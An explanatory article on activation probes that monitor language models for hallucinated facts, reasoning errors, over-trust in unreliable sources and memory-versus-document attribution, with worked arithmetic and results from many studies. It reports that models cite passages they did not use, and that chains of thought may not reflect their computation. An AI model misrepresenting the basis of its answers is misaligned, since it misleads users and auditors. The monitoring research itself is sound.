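# Activation Probes That Flag Unreliable Sources and Reasoning Errors in Language Models

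## What a probe reads and what counts as a bad decision

An activation probe is a small classifier attached to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. As the model works, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe uses some of them to score a property of that work, such as how likely it is that the latest sentence is false. Researchers first built probes to find where a neural network holds particular information. Many now build them as live monitors, because a probe takes very little compute and needs no second model or web search, so it can score a text while the model is still writing it. A score above a chosen threshold raises a flag, which can trigger anything from a log entry to stopping the model.

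Some monitors detect misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon. Others detect bad decisions, in which the model relies on an unreliable source, makes up a fact, or takes a reasoning step that does not follow. These errors matter wherever people have a model read documents for them and then act on its summary.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the computation into three phases. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Finally, a step called the unembedding converts the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again, so each token of an answer requires one more pass through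 the layers.

Probes read the vectors in the middle phase. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. An activation is the content of the stream at one layer for one token.

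*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A 500-token answer from Gaperon therefore produces 16,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers. Looking at these numbers one by one would not help much. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the 17th number in an activation to mean anything by itself. Researchers tend to find meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers.

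The choice of token also matters because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last position can draw on the entire text so far, so a probe meant to judge a whole answer often reads there.

### A weighted vote

The standard probe is a single line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A negative weight reverses the sign of a number's contribution. The probe then adds b, and the sigmoid function converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. With a toy activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.8, 0.3, −1) and a constant of 0.2, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is about 0.73. For a real activation of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097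 adjustable values, and training finds values that separate labelled examples of good and bad cases.

A probe this simple can find only information that the model already represents in an easily readable form, which is part of its appeal. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it. The paper also compares probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it.

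The formula applies to any activation, so a probe can score every token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does this and gives each name, date or citation the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits, and averaging the scores would dilute the signal from it.

### Measuring how well a probe works

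AUROC (some papers write AUC) is one of two measures that recur throughout the literature. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose a probe gives three false sentences the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four true sentences 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The false sentence scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one false and one true sentence. In the other two, the true sentence at 0.7 outscores the false ones at 0.6 and 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

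AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but flagging sentences with a probe does. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of false sentences the probe flags when the threshold is set to give that rate. For example, if a threshold wrongly flags two of twenty true sentences, the false positive rate is 10 percent. If the same threshold flags six of ten false sentences, recall at a 10 percent false positive rate is 60 percent.

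The second measure, recall at a fixed false positive rate, usually makes a probe look less reliable than AUROC does. On long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe by Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.87, but its recall was only 65 percent at a 10 percent false positive rate. If 50 of 1,000 names and dates were fabricated, a probe with those rates would catch about 32 of them and also flag 95 sound ones, so roughly three in four flags would be false alarms.

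### Three faults in one summary

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models on message threads in which sources disagree. In one example, a manager asks what share of its customers a company keeps each year and pastes in a thread with four sources. An analyst claims 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.97 to 49.03, while the other sources put retention at about 82 percent. The analyst's interval is impossible, because with a sample of 2,400 a correct one would be about four points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still estimated retention at 52 to 55 percent.

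This is reliance on a poor source. The model gave the evidence too much weight, which would be a mistake even if 49 percent later turned out to be correct. A probe that had learned only to tell right answers from wrong ones would not necessarily flag it.

How much weight a source deserves is not always obvious, either. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes an audit that attributed wrong answers to a source and told the models that this source was right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. Gemma adopted the wrong answer in 1.3 percent of cases when the stated reliability was 20 percent, and in 58.6 percent when it was 90 percent. The prompt had given Gemma a reason to trust the source at 90 percent, and the audit does not classify the higher rate as over-deference. Qwen3-32B's rate barely changed, from 27.3 percent at the lowest stated reliability to 25.9 percent at the highest.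 This seems more worrying, although Qwen's rate at 90 percent is less than half of Gemma's.

Suppose the model also adds to the summary that an industry survey, complete with publisher and date, supports the 82 percent figure, when nobody ever carried out such a survey. This is a fabricated fact, which is a kind of hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported. The analyst's 49 percent figure came from contextual knowledge, which is what a model reads in its prompt or in retrieved documents, but the survey came from no document. The model had no such survey to recall when it went beyond the thread and relied on parametric knowledge, which is what a model recalls from its weights.

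A source's reputation, stored in a model's weights, can also affect how much the model trusts a document in its prompt, which is another way of relying on the wrong source. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a vision-language model rated articles from prestigious news brands as credible even when the content had red flags, and rated well-sourced articles from low-prestige brands as not credible. The brand counted about 1.8 times as much as the content. When the same model was asked only about the sourcing, its answers followed the content, not the brand.

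Finally, suppose the summary uses the sound figure of 82 percent but adds 18 and 18 to conclude that the company will lose 36 percent of today's customers within two years. If the rate holds, the right answer is about 33 percent, because the second year's loss applies only to the customers who stayed. The source is fine and the summary invents nothing, but this reasoning step is faulty.

Someone checking the summary would need to check each fault differently, by judging the analyst's statistics, searching for the survey and redoing the sum. The same applies to probes. Obeso and colleagues designed their probe to detect fabricated names, dates and citations, and they state that it does not explicitly target reasoning errors or contradictions of a supplied document. It was still fairly good at scoring wrong mathematical answers above right ones, so the faults may share some internal trace,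 but a good result on one fault is weak evidence about the others.

### Why reading the text may not be enough

A model can sound equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong, so reading its answer carefully is not a reliable alternative to using a probe. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) attributes part of this problem to models generating text one token at a time, without being able to revise earlier tokens. Its example is a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest", which GPT-4 completed with "dwarf planet in our solar system". This is false, since Pluto is the second largest. Each word was a plausible next word, but once the sentence had reached "smallest", only a contorted ending could have made it true.

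Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One complete chain with its answer is a trace. The chain would make an excellent audit record if it reliably described the computation behind the answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that it does, partly because the wrong traces in their tests expressed almost as much confidence as the right ones. Another common check is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers, but this can also fail. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agree on a wrong result while the activation lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example from a very small model shows that such cases occur, but not how often.

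Sometimes a model writes a warning in its trace, but the warning changes little. In the retention thread, Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight. When Pradhan and Goley showed three Claude models the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible interval every time. Inside the thread, the same models questioned it in only 15 to 29 percent of traces, and they still endorsed the source in roughly half to three quarters of those. Searching the traces for expressions of doubt would therefore miss most of the problem.

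None of this proves that the activations contain information that the text doesn't. To show that, a probe has to outperform a classifier given only the text.

### Early history

The history of truth probing begins with image recognition, where Alain and Bengio trained a separate probe at each of many points in networks such as ResNet-50 and found that the correct label became easier to read off with depth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth inside language models without using labels. They paired each question with the answers "Yes" and "No" and searched for a direction along which the two probabilities add up to one and are not both one half. This gave 71.2 percent accuracy on average, compared with 67.2 percent from the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent from a probe trained with labels.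 Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements labeled as true or false and tested each classifier on a topic absent from its training. Accuracy averaged 71 to 83 percent depending on the model. Their title overstates this result by referring to "lying", because the model was mostly reading sentences it had not written. On sentences that one model had generated itself, accuracy was only 56 to 64 percent until Azaria and Mitchell adjusted the threshold. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements, such as which country a city is in, and found that true and false ones separate along a straight line in activation space. The pattern was more general in larger models.

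Researchers soon questioned these results. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe may detect close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China", which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined why probes and models' answers disagree. They found few cases in which both were confident and only the probe was right. More often, one of the two had low confidence, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its statement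 is true.

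## How a probe is trained

To train a probe, researchers usually collect a model's outputs, label them, store the corresponding activations, choose a layer and a token to read from, fit the probe's weights, and then set a threshold on held-out data. The probe learns whatever separates the bad examples from the good ones, so disputes over what truth probes measure are partly disputes about training data.

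### Collecting and labelling examples

Yuan and colleagues built a probe for reasoning errors in roughly the following order. They had a model write one chain of thought for each of 100 competition mathematics problems, and labelled a trace 1 if its final answer differed from the reference answer and 0 if it matched. They saved the activation at the last token of each trace, at every candidate layer, and rescaled each number in the activation to have the same average and spread across the traces. For each layer, they fitted a probe on four fifths of the traces and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every trace had been tested. They kept the layer with the highest average AUROC and refitted its probe on all 100 traces.

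Training a probe takes little data. With Qwen2.5-3B, a probe trained on 20 problems reached an AUROC of 0.956. But the labels are crude. A trace that reaches the right answer through a bad step counts as good, and a label of 1 doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

Mathematical answers are easy to label because there is an answer key. Labelling invented names and dates takes a web search, and for vaguer properties researchers often use another language model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write and label training examples for probes that detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They acknowledge that the probes may simply reproduce the way GPT-4o applies the label "high stakes". They also discarded examples in which single words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

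When bad cases are scarce, it helps to train on every good case available. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this on spam emails, giving each spam email extra weight in the linear probes so that ordinary emails did not dominate training. With one to ten spam emails, training on 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equally small number raised AUROC by 0.045 on average for the five best probes. With 50 or more spam emails, the gain disappeared. Doubling the spam with emails written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but adding enough synthetic spam for a ten- or twentyfold increase made the probes worse, probably because they began to fit the style of the synthetic text.

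No layer is best everywhere. Yuan and colleagues found the strongest signal 70 to 85 percent of the way through their models, while McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80. The choice may not matter much. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions, and about eight layers were typically hard to distinguish statistically from the best one. But they picked the best layer using the same questions they used to report its score, which tends to inflate the score. They did keep the right and wrong answers to each question on the same side of the data split, so the probe was not tested on questions it had been trained on.

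### Two ways to find the weights

Most probes use regularised logistic regression. Let y be 1 for a wrong case and 0 for a correct one, and let p be the probe's output, sigmoid(w·h + b). Training searches for the w and b that minimize

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (1/2C) ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the N training examples. The first term punishes confident mistakes. A wrong case with p = 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the sum, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30. The second term punishes large weights, since ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, and a smaller C makes this penalty stronger. The penalty matters because a probe with 4,096 weights and 100 examples can usually separate the examples perfectly in many different ways, most of which depend on accidents of the sample. Yuan and colleagues set C to 0.1.

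The difference-of-means probe needs no search at all. It takes the average activation of the wrong cases, μ₁, and of the correct cases, μ₀, and draws an arrow from one to the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2

The formula for b puts the boundary halfway between the averages. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (1, 0) for correct cases and (3, 2) for wrong cases. Then w = (2, 2). At the midpoint, (2, 1), w·h is 6, so b = −6. A new activation of (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 2×1 − 6 = 2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.88.

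Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means because logistic regression can miss the direction for truth. If the activations also vary along a second direction, say for topic, that partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression may tilt w to cancel the effect of topic. The tilted w separates true from false cases well but no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means avoids this tilt as long as topics are balanced between true and false cases. The two methods classified about equally well in Marks and Tegmark's tests and in those of Mishra and colleagues.

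### From a score to a probability

The probe's output depends on the scale of w and b, so 0.88 may not mean an 88 percent chance that the case is wrong. Doubling both leaves the boundary and the ranking of cases unchanged, but it raises the new activation's score from 2 to 4 and the output from 0.88 to 0.98. AUROC can't distinguish the two versions of the probe because it depends only on the ranking.

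The correct probability depends on how widely the cases scatter around their group averages, which the difference-of-means formula ignores. If both groups are equally common and normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction, 0.88 is correct. With a variance of 4, the groups overlap far more and the correct probability is 0.62. The probability also depends on how common errors are. A score that corresponds to a 0.88 probability of error when half the training cases are wrong corresponds to only 0.28 if 5 percent of cases are wrong in actual use and nothing else changes.

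A probe is calibrated if its scores match the actual error rates, so that 88 percent of the cases it scores at 0.88 are wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts cases into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the error rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier that gives every case the overall error rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling cases apart.

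The calibration error of raw probe scores varies widely. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues had an error of 0.341. Platt scaling, which uses separate data to fit a small logistic regression from raw scores to actual outcomes, cut it to 0.135, still well above the 0.05 they cite as good. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports errors of only 0.025 to 0.049 for classifiers of toxic comments without any correction, but its test data were of the same kind as its training data. Corrections can also work less well on new kinds of data. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four corrections on models that guess secret words from another model's activations. All four brought the error close to zero on a random split, but they did less well on words absent from the data used to fit them.

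A threshold can be set without calibrated scores. To allow a 5 percent false positive rate, one can score 200 held-out good cases and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. The threshold can also take into account that some mistakes are worse than others. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose a threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. The data they used to choose it differed in kind from the test data, so the test also showed whether the threshold worked on a different kind of data.

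### Combining many tokens

Suppose the third token of a five-token answer is an invented year, and w·h + b gives the tokens scores of −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1. The result for the whole answer depends heavily on how the probe combines these scores.

| Method | Calculation | Combined score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | score of the final token | −1 | 0.27 |
| Mean | average of all scores | 0 | 0.50 |
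| Maximum | highest score | 4 | 0.98 |
| Attention | average weighted by learned relevance | 2.24 | 0.90 |

An attention probe has two lists of weights. One gives each token a score, as before, and the other gives it a relevance value. The softmax function converts the relevance values into shares that add up to one. In the example, the third token has a relevance of 2 and the others 0, so its score gets 65 percent of the weight. Taking the maximum token score is the most sensitive method for catching a single bad token, but it is also the most prone to false alarms, which are more likely in long answers.

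In comparisons of these methods, attention probes have at best a modest lead on most tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention probes did only slightly better than mean probes, and that last-token probes did consistently poorly. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that mean probes beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets and lost to them on another. Its attention probes mostly matched whichever simple method worked better on the data, and did better with eight sets of attention weights than with one. Some of the lead can also come from poorly fitted baselines, since EleutherAI's mean probes improved when it changed the fitting algorithm.

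*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict which multiple-choice answer DeepSeek-R1 would give, based on its chain of thought so far. An attention probe was right 88 percent of the time and a linear probe only 32 percent, apparently because the coming answer is readable only at certain tokens. Kramár and colleagues also found a clear gap, with a weighted test error of 3.5 percent for an attention probe and 6.2 percent for a linear probe that averages over tokens. However, their attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, so attention may not explain the whole difference. It also missed 88 percent of attacks in very long prompts, which led them to design other probes for those prompts.

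Attention seems worth trying when the evidence sits in a few tokens and there are plenty of labelled examples. With few examples, McKenzie and colleagues got the best results from the mean. This is probably because an attention probe must also learn which tokens to focus on, and it has little to learn from when bad cases are rare (*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, 2026).

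### More flexible probes

A small neural network can find patterns that no single direction captures, but it seems to help little with detecting correctness. Mishra and colleagues found no meaningful gain from a network with 128 hidden units, and Yuan and colleagues measured 0.944 for a network and 0.955 for a linear probe on reasoning errors. However, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that networks clearly beat linear probes at flagging hallucinated tokens. Its method also uses a more elaborate training loss, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the network.

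Obeso and colleagues trained low-rank adapters along with the probe. These are small sets of extra weights added to the language model's own, and training them can make the signal easier for the probe to read. The adapters also change the model itself, which can alter what it writes. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty that keeps the adapted model close to the original, for instance by comparing the probabilities the two versions give to each next token.

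### Checking that the probe reads the model

A flexible probe can score well by memorizing its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every distinct word had a random tag, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The difference, which they call selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network. The network's high score on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because the network could learn random tags almost as well.

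Whole answers don't recur the way words do, so studies of correctness usually shuffle the labels and check that the probe falls to chance on new cases. In *Reasoning Theater*, an attention probe with random labels dropped to 28 percent. Sometimes a simple shuffle isn't enough. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, so that the control probes could exploit only position. The probes trained on the true labels still beat them by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another.

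*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks. Its method scored 74 percent on random tags, even though the paper's other tests suggested the method was highly selective. The random tags are assigned to real words, and a model's activations contain the identity of those words, so a high score on these tags need not come from the probe alone.

A text-only baseline tests whether the activations add anything to the text. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of the first reasoning step, weighted by how distinctive each word is, and it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59. A probe on the activation at the same step reached 0.79. They conclude that the models conceal what they know, but that is too strong, because a classifier that counts words can't check a calculation, and a better reader might see the error in the text. McKenzie and colleagues compared their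 probe on Llama-3.3-70B with both a word-count baseline and the same model prompted to judge the text. The probe easily beat the word counts, but the prompted model scored 0.929 to the probe's 0.916. A probe can still be useful in that situation because it takes much less compute, but the result doesn't show that the activations contain information missing from the text.

Neither check catches a probe that has learned the wrong property. If all the bad examples come from one dataset and all the good ones from another, the probe can learn to recognize the dataset. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this, because it breaks the labels' link to the dataset as well as their link to the intended property. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe whose perfect accuracy depended entirely on format. The remedy is to test the probe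 on data from other sources. When Mishra and colleagues tested their probe on medical specialties it had not seen, within the same exam dataset, AUROC fell by only about 0.03. On two other sets of medical exam questions it fell by 0.12 and 0.21, which a random split of the original data would not have shown.

### Decodable information may go unused

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the activations contain the information. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) could identify the speaker from a speech model's activations with 94.5 percent accuracy, but the speech sound with only 70.3 percent. They point out that this doesn't mean the speaker affects those activations more than the speech sound does.

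A probe can read information that the model does not use. In the two-number example, suppose the next layer uses only the first number minus the second. The probe easily separates the average correct case, (1, 0), from the average wrong case, (3, 2), but the layer gets 1 from both. Deleting the probe's direction from the activations would not change what this layer computes.

*When and How Long?* (2026) found something similar in real models, using questions about the time between calendar dates. A probe could read the day of the year from one layer, but removing the probe's direction had no effect on the models' answers. The researchers also searched for directions that drive the answers and found four. Removing those four at the same layer made performance collapse. The angle between them and the probe's direction was no different from what chance would produce.

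A failed removal is not conclusive, since the same information may survive along other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives this caution in its subtitle, and its title suggests training a new probe after the removal to see whether it still works. The fitting method also matters, since Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions influenced a model's output more than logistic ones did, despite similar accuracy. This may not matter for raising a flag, because a signal that reliably accompanies errors is useful whether or not the model uses it. It matters much more for citing a probe's score as the reason for an answer, or for correcting the answer by editing the activations.

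## Detecting whether an answer came from a document or from memory

Knowing where an answer came from helps an auditor find the mistake in it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) gives an example based on a case that Air Canada lost. A chatbot tells a customer that they have 90 days to claim a bereavement fare, but no such rule exists. If the chatbot took the rule from a policy document, the auditor should check whether the document is wrong or the model misread it. If the rule came from the model's weights, the airline needs to put the real policy in the prompt, or have someone check such answers against it.

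Contributive attribution means finding the source that produced an answer. Corroborative attribution means finding a source that supports the answer, whether or not the model used it. Both terms come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023).

### Why citations don't settle the question

Many systems retrieve documents and have the model cite them, but a citation can point to a passage that the model didn't use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original number must have recalled it. Six models with up to 14.8 billion parameters answered from memory in 1.2 to 15.7 percent of classifiable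 cases. The four largest attached a citation to 89 to 100 percent of these recalled answers. The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6 percent of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off.

A standard check uses a small model to score whether the cited passage supports the claim. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC for separating recalled answers from document-based ones was 0.532, barely better than guessing. The edits in this test had removed the original number from every passage, so the checker failed to detect a contradiction between the recalled answer and the cited passage. Abbas and colleagues attribute the low score to the model citing a passage that agrees with its recalled answer, which can't have happened here because no passage still contained that number. Their explanation fits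 ordinary use better, where documents and memory usually agree and a support check has no mismatch to detect.

Another approach is to delete a passage from the prompt and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts, then gave them passages from those texts mixed with passages they had not been trained on. They adapted four existing methods to label each passage as known or new. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Deleting a passage doesn't remove what the model learned from the same text in training, so a small drop in the answer's likelihood can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its content.

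### Early probes used contradictions

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, looked in a model's activations for signs of whether its answer came from the prompt or from memory. They first had the model complete a factual sentence, and treated its completion as parametric knowledge whether or not it was true. They then put a contradictory statement before the same sentence, using a false answer of the right type to which the model assigned a very low probability. For example, Llama3-8B normally places the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, but it answered Lyon after a statement that the agency is there, so they labeled the example "context". Phi-1.5 still answered Amazon after a statement that Microsoft owns Goodreads, so they labeled that example "memory". They discarded answers that matched neither source.

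Their linear probes read the outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward networks at each layer. To test whether the probes generalized, they trained the probes on seven of eight groups of facts, such as geography or religion, and tested them on the remaining group. The best accuracy was 87 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. It came from layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, at the words that state the relation, such as "is headquartered in". Accuracy was about 50 percent at the first token of the prompt, as expected, because that token comes before the contradiction.

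The probes also beat chance on activations from the false answer itself, before the model had read the sentence it had to complete. A probe at that point can only be predicting which source the model will use. It may partly rely on how familiar the subject is, since the models answered from memory more often for subjects that appear frequently in training text. The first-token control doesn't rule this out, because the first token of a long name does little to identify the subject. Accuracy also varied with the training sample, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points, because the models rarely answered from memory and the balanced training sets were therefore small.

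A more basic limitation, which Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge, is that the document contradicts the model's memory in all their examples. In ordinary use, the two often agree, or only one of them contains the answer. A probe trained on contradictions may learn how a model resolves them rather than where an answer came from.

### AttriWiki: labels without contradictions

Brink and colleagues avoid contradictions by building examples in which only one source can supply the answer. Their pipeline, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. Suppose a passage describes *Frankenstein* as a novel by Mary Shelley. The pipeline tests whether the model can produce her name without seeing it. It tries a plain question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and the passage cut off just before the name. If the model answers correctly even once, the name counts as known.

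If the model can supply the name from memory, GPT-4o-mini deletes every mention of Shelley from the passage and adds an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", which the model can then complete only from memory. If the model fails all three tests, Shelley's name stays in the passage, and the model has to find it there. GPT-4o-mini deletes a different name from these passages so that the label can't be inferred from signs of editing. This method produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, without manual labelling.

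The main probe reads every layer at once. It learns a weight αₗ for each layer, with the weights adding up to one, and applies the usual linear formula to the blended activation:

h̄ = Σ αₗhₗ

The probe's output is the probability that the answer came from memory. The researchers tried the probe at two positions, the first token the model generates and the last token of the name. At the first generated token, the learned weights were largest at layer 16 of 32 for Llama, 19 of 32 for Mistral and 21 of 28 for Qwen. Blending layers raised the score from about 0.84, for a probe on the final layer alone, to about 0.92.

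These scores are macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the two sources, so guessing gives about 0.5. The table shows macro-F1 on AttriWiki and on the contradictory prompts of Tighidet and colleagues, and accuracy on two sets of questions. The text-only column gives the better of two classifiers that saw only the passages. Columns to the right of "AttriWiki, end of name" use the probe at the first generated token.

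| Model | AttriWiki, text only | AttriWiki, first token | AttriWiki, end of name | SQuAD | WebQuestions | Contradictory prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.663 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.667 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.918 | 0.996 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.675 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.793 |

The SQuAD questions came with a passage containing the answer, and Brink and colleagues removed any question that the model could answer without it. The WebQuestions prompts had no passage, so those answers had to come from memory. A probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would get a perfect score. To rule this out, they paired questions the model could answer from memory with random passages, and the probe still classified 92 percent of the answers as coming from memory.

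On contradictory prompts, the probe beat the older method, which scored 0.640 to 0.757 on the same models. Brink and colleagues conclude that training without contradictions may be preferable. But their probe also reads a different token and blends all the layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Their probe did worse on some topics, such as companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers. On those questions, it scored 0.633 on Qwen, compared with 0.762 for the older probe.

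Each new model needs its own probe. Adding Qwen cost $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees, and each model took roughly 10 hours on one GPU. Training the probe itself took less than a minute.

### When either source could have supplied the answer

The high scores on AttriWiki are less impressive than they look, because the answer appears in the prompt when the label is "context" and not when it is "memory". A program that searched the prompt for the answer would separate the two almost perfectly without reading any activations. The text-only classifiers don't test for this shortcut, because their input didn't include the answer.

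In the most informative test, Brink and colleagues gave Llama a passage that contained the right answer in an unrelated context. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72 percent. The accuracy of a small neural network, which had done slightly better than the linear probe on AttriWiki, fell to 54 percent, so the network had apparently learned mostly to detect repeated words. The linear probe seems to have learned something more, but it was far less reliable here than on the standard test.

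When a relevant passage and the model's memory could both supply the answer, the probe attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the passage, so it doesn't just detect whether the model knows a fact. The attributions may still be wrong, because nobody knows which source the model used in each case. The overall rate is at least plausible. When Abbas and colleagues edited the passages for 220 answers that Qwen2.5-7B could also give without them, the model followed the edited passage 191 times, also 87 percent. Running the probe on such cases before editing the passages would show whether it can identify the ones where the model will follow the edit.

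Abbas and colleagues tested signals from the probabilities a model assigns to its next token, rather than activation probes. The best signals measured how much the documents changed these probabilities at the disputed number, with an average AUROC of 0.79. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC of one such signal fell from 0.776 to 0.651 when they considered only answers the model could have given from memory. They conclude that this signal measures what a model knows more than what it uses. Signals measured only with the documents present were no better than chance on five of the six models, and they infer that any detector reading the model's state during generation measures the wrong quantity. This inference is too broad, because the AttriWiki probe reads activations with the documents present and still scored 0.77 to 0.81 on contradictory prompts.

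Useful flags are harder to achieve when recalled answers are rare. If missing a recalled answer is c times as bad as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when precision exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be right, but the best precision Abbas and colleagues achieved was 0.45. If a miss is five times as bad, a precision of 0.17 is enough.

### Using the wrong source and getting the wrong answer

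Brink and colleagues also tested whether models make more mistakes when they rely on the wrong source. They paired questions the models could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and questions the models couldn't answer from memory with the right passages. When a model should have used memory but the probe indicated that it had used the passage, the error rate was up to about 70 percent higher than when the probe indicated the right source. When the model should have used the passage but the probe indicated memory, the error rate was about 30 percent higher.

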